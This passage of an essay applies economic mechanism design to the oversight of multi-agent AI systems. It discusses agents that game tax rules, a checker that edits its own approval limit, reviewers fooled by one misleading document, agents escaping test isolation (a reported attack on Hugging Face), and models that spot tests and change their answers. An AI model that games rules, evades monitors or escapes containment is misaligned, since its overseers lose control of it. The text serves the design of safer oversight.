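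In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision that affects no one else, the planner found nearly the same taxes as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the full simulation with four agents, it improved on the Saez formula by more than 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The Saez formula requires an estimate of how strongly income responds to tax rates. Zheng and colleagues estimated this in the usual way, from the simulated agents' incomes and taxes, and got about 0.87. The formula worked best with a value of about 3, so even a careful estimate from past behaviour would have led to the wrong rule. They attribute much of the mismatch to interactions between agents. For example, when the top builder faced a higher tax, it bought less wood and stone, so agents in lower brackets earned less too.

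The agents also learned to game the taxes by moving income between years. A simplified schedule with made-up rates shows how this can lower their tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays 50 + 10 = 60. With the rates reversed, it would pay 20 on steady earnings and 60 on uneven ones. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. A tax on the two-year total would remove the gain from timing, for the same reason that a cap per task defeats repeated calls.

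Zheng and colleagues claim that their method doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the agents adapt along with the policy. This is right for the responses the simulation contains. Its agents can work less or at different times, but they can't hide income, since the software taxes whatever they earn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions, and on the chosen measure of welfare.

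Language models can adapt without any retraining. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, built a similar two-level economy from copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights stayed fixed. Up to 100 workers chose their weekly hours, and a planner proposed changes to the tax brackets. The software added past choices and their results to each agent's prompt, so all the learning happened in text. (*TaxAgent* (2025) also gives the planner's job to a language model.)

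How long the planner waited before changing the taxes again had a large effect.

| Steps between tax changes | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

After a change in the tax schedule, the workers took about 120 steps to settle. A planner that changed it again sooner was judging each schedule by workers who were still adjusting to it. The runs with short tax years also lasted only 310 steps, compared with 6,000, which may explain part of the difference, although the planner made a similar number of changes in both (about 39 and 47). The workers were also given advice in their prompts. A typical prompt told a worker that cutting its hours had lowered its utility and that it should work more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed model can adapt through its prompt, but weaker evidence that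 it would adapt without such advice.

Memory can also carry behaviour over from old rules to new ones. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) studied agents in a game where the benefit of taking part depends on how many others do. The agents' choices depended heavily on past rounds that didn't affect the current payoffs, which rational players in standard theory would ignore. If this holds more widely, two groups of agents with the same model and the same current rules could behave differently because one had worked under different rules before. Clearing the agents' memory when the rules change would make a comparison fairer, but the agents would lose whatever they had learned about their work.

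### Agents that write and apply the rules

In an agent system, the same models often do the work and operate the rules, whereas buyers in an ordinary market don't run the auction software. An agent that approves payments is part of the approval rule, and one that starts helpers decides how many principals the system has. Fei and colleagues gave two of their eight structures an observer agent that reads the record after each step and can issue warnings or force a decision. Their Tang structure did very well with one model and badly with another under the same written rules. The model that carried out the review had changed, so the two systems had different rules in practice. Human reviewers are part of R in the same sense, and Anthropic found that both people and its classifier miss dangerous actions.

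*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) goes further and makes a language model the designer. This model can add rules to the other agents' prompts, change how many rounds of messages they exchange, and potentially change who may message whom. Strict limits apply to what it can propose. But it also reads material from the other agents' contexts, so an agent might influence the next rule by what it writes. The rule set then changes over time:

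R at the next step = G(current R, b, e)

G stands for the procedure by which rules change. The designers no longer choose R directly, and only what they build into G is fixed. Suppose the checker at the invoice company may edit the configuration file that contains the €10,000 approval limit. Testing the payer under that limit would reveal little, because the checker could later raise it. If G allowed only the finance officer to change the limit, that rule would again be separate from the agents' behaviour, even if agents wrote the rest of the file.

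A company might add another agent to watch the checker, but then someone has to watch that agent too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this old problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He distinguished the game that rule-makers want people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. He argued that an equilibrium of the intended game does not make the rules self-enforcing, because it shows only that no other legal move is better, and an illegal one might be. Enforcement succeeds only if illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. If enforcement depends on guards, the true game includes their illegal moves too.

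Hurwicz thought there were several ways to avoid an endless chain of guards, each watching the one before. Some guards may be honest and have the power to keep others honest. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, provided that watching works. All of these depend on how the guards or voters behave. The circle looks especially doubtful for AI agents, because one misleading document might deceive all three reviewers if they run on the same model.

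Some economists conclude that rules and behaviour were never separate. They see an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of conduct that everyone, including those who punish violations, has reason to continue as long as the others do. Hurwicz notes that Andrew Schotter's 1981 book included policing, by the group itself or an outside authority, in its definition of a social institution. On this view, the requirement that the finance officer review large bills exists only while the officer has reason to read them. Suppose reading a bill costs €2 of the officer's time and a missed fraud costs €1,000. Reading is worthwhile only if more than one bill in 500 is fraudulent. If the review deters enough fraud to push the rate below this, the officer has reason to stop reading, and the requirement no longer protects against fraud.

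That account works well for rules that people or agents must keep applying, but other constraints hold without anyone's compliance. Hurwicz's examples include spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, and an island too far from shore for a prisoner to swim. An agent that has no payment function and no other route to the bank is in much the same position as the prisoner. It can't make a payment whether or not it accepts the rule or fears a penalty, and no guard needs to watch it. Somebody still has to install such a constraint and can later remove it, so the guardian problem remains, but it arises only when someone changes the software, which happens much less often than payments do.

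### Actions that nobody listed

Hurwicz's rule-maker knows what the illegal moves are, but the designers of an agent system may not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

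An unlisted action creates a gap between the rules the designers describe and the rules the software implements. A flaw in the software is part of the real R from the start, but it changes nothing until an agent finds it. How strict the rules are in practice therefore depends on how well the agents search. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw. An agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, and an agent ten times better at searching has about a 10% chance. With a thousand agents of the original ability making 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99.99%. A test with one weaker agent could therefore find no problem in a system that would fail with many agents or a stronger one.

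This also limits AuthorityLens and social laws, whose effectiveness depends on the quality of their lists of routes and actions. Infosecurity Magazine's conclusion for security teams is that a written policy of least privilege doesn't prove which permissions an agent had when it acted. Records of each decision and the permissions in force can show that a rule failed, though usually afterwards.

### When the separation holds

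A company can still predict an outcome from its rules if enforcement is outside the agents' reach. Hagverdiyev's replayed choices and Muruaga's tests of his monitor show that a correct check stops a forbidden call when the call reaches it. Neither experiment gave capable agents the chance to look for a way around the check, so it is an assumption that they couldn't find one. That assumption is doubtful for the most capable agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents.

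That doesn't justify dropping the reference monitor and letting the model judge its own permissions. For an invoice-paying agent with three tools, the company can check most of the possible ways around the monitor, but it is much less likely to manage this for an agent that can run any command on a networked computer.

Limits on outcomes hold up better than limits on single actions when agents adapt. Simple counting proves this for the cap of 10 records per task, and Pandey and colleagues' running total, which stopped every excess disclosure in their calendar test, supports it experimentally. But the proof assumes that the software counts every call, including calls by helpers, and that the agent can't start more tasks. If the agent can split one job into ten tasks, it can still read all 100 records. The company should attach the limit to something the agent can't multiply, such as the supplier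 register over a whole day. It also needs an outcome that software can measure, such as the number of records read. Software can't easily measure how much an outsider learned from the slot that a scheduling assistant chose to offer.

Re-testing deals with changes in b that the software doesn't block. Chen found that replacing one model with its successor made the same rule much more dangerous, which shows the need for re-testing but not that passing a new test predicts safe behaviour in use. A test has to last long enough for the agents to adapt, which took about 120 steps in Karten and colleagues' economy and could take more or less time elsewhere. Re-testing also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as they do at work. Cobben and colleagues found signs in only 0.34% of cases that the ten models they studied recognised the stories as tests and changed their answers to pass. Their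 method can detect this only if a model mentions it in its written reasoning.

The invoice company could improve such tests by following the example of Zheng and colleagues' random taxes and trying its agents under many versions of a rule before choosing one. It would then learn how their behaviour changes with the rule, not just how they behave under the current one. But agents with memory change a little with every invoice they process, so the company also has to decide how much change calls for a new test, and none of these studies gives a threshold.
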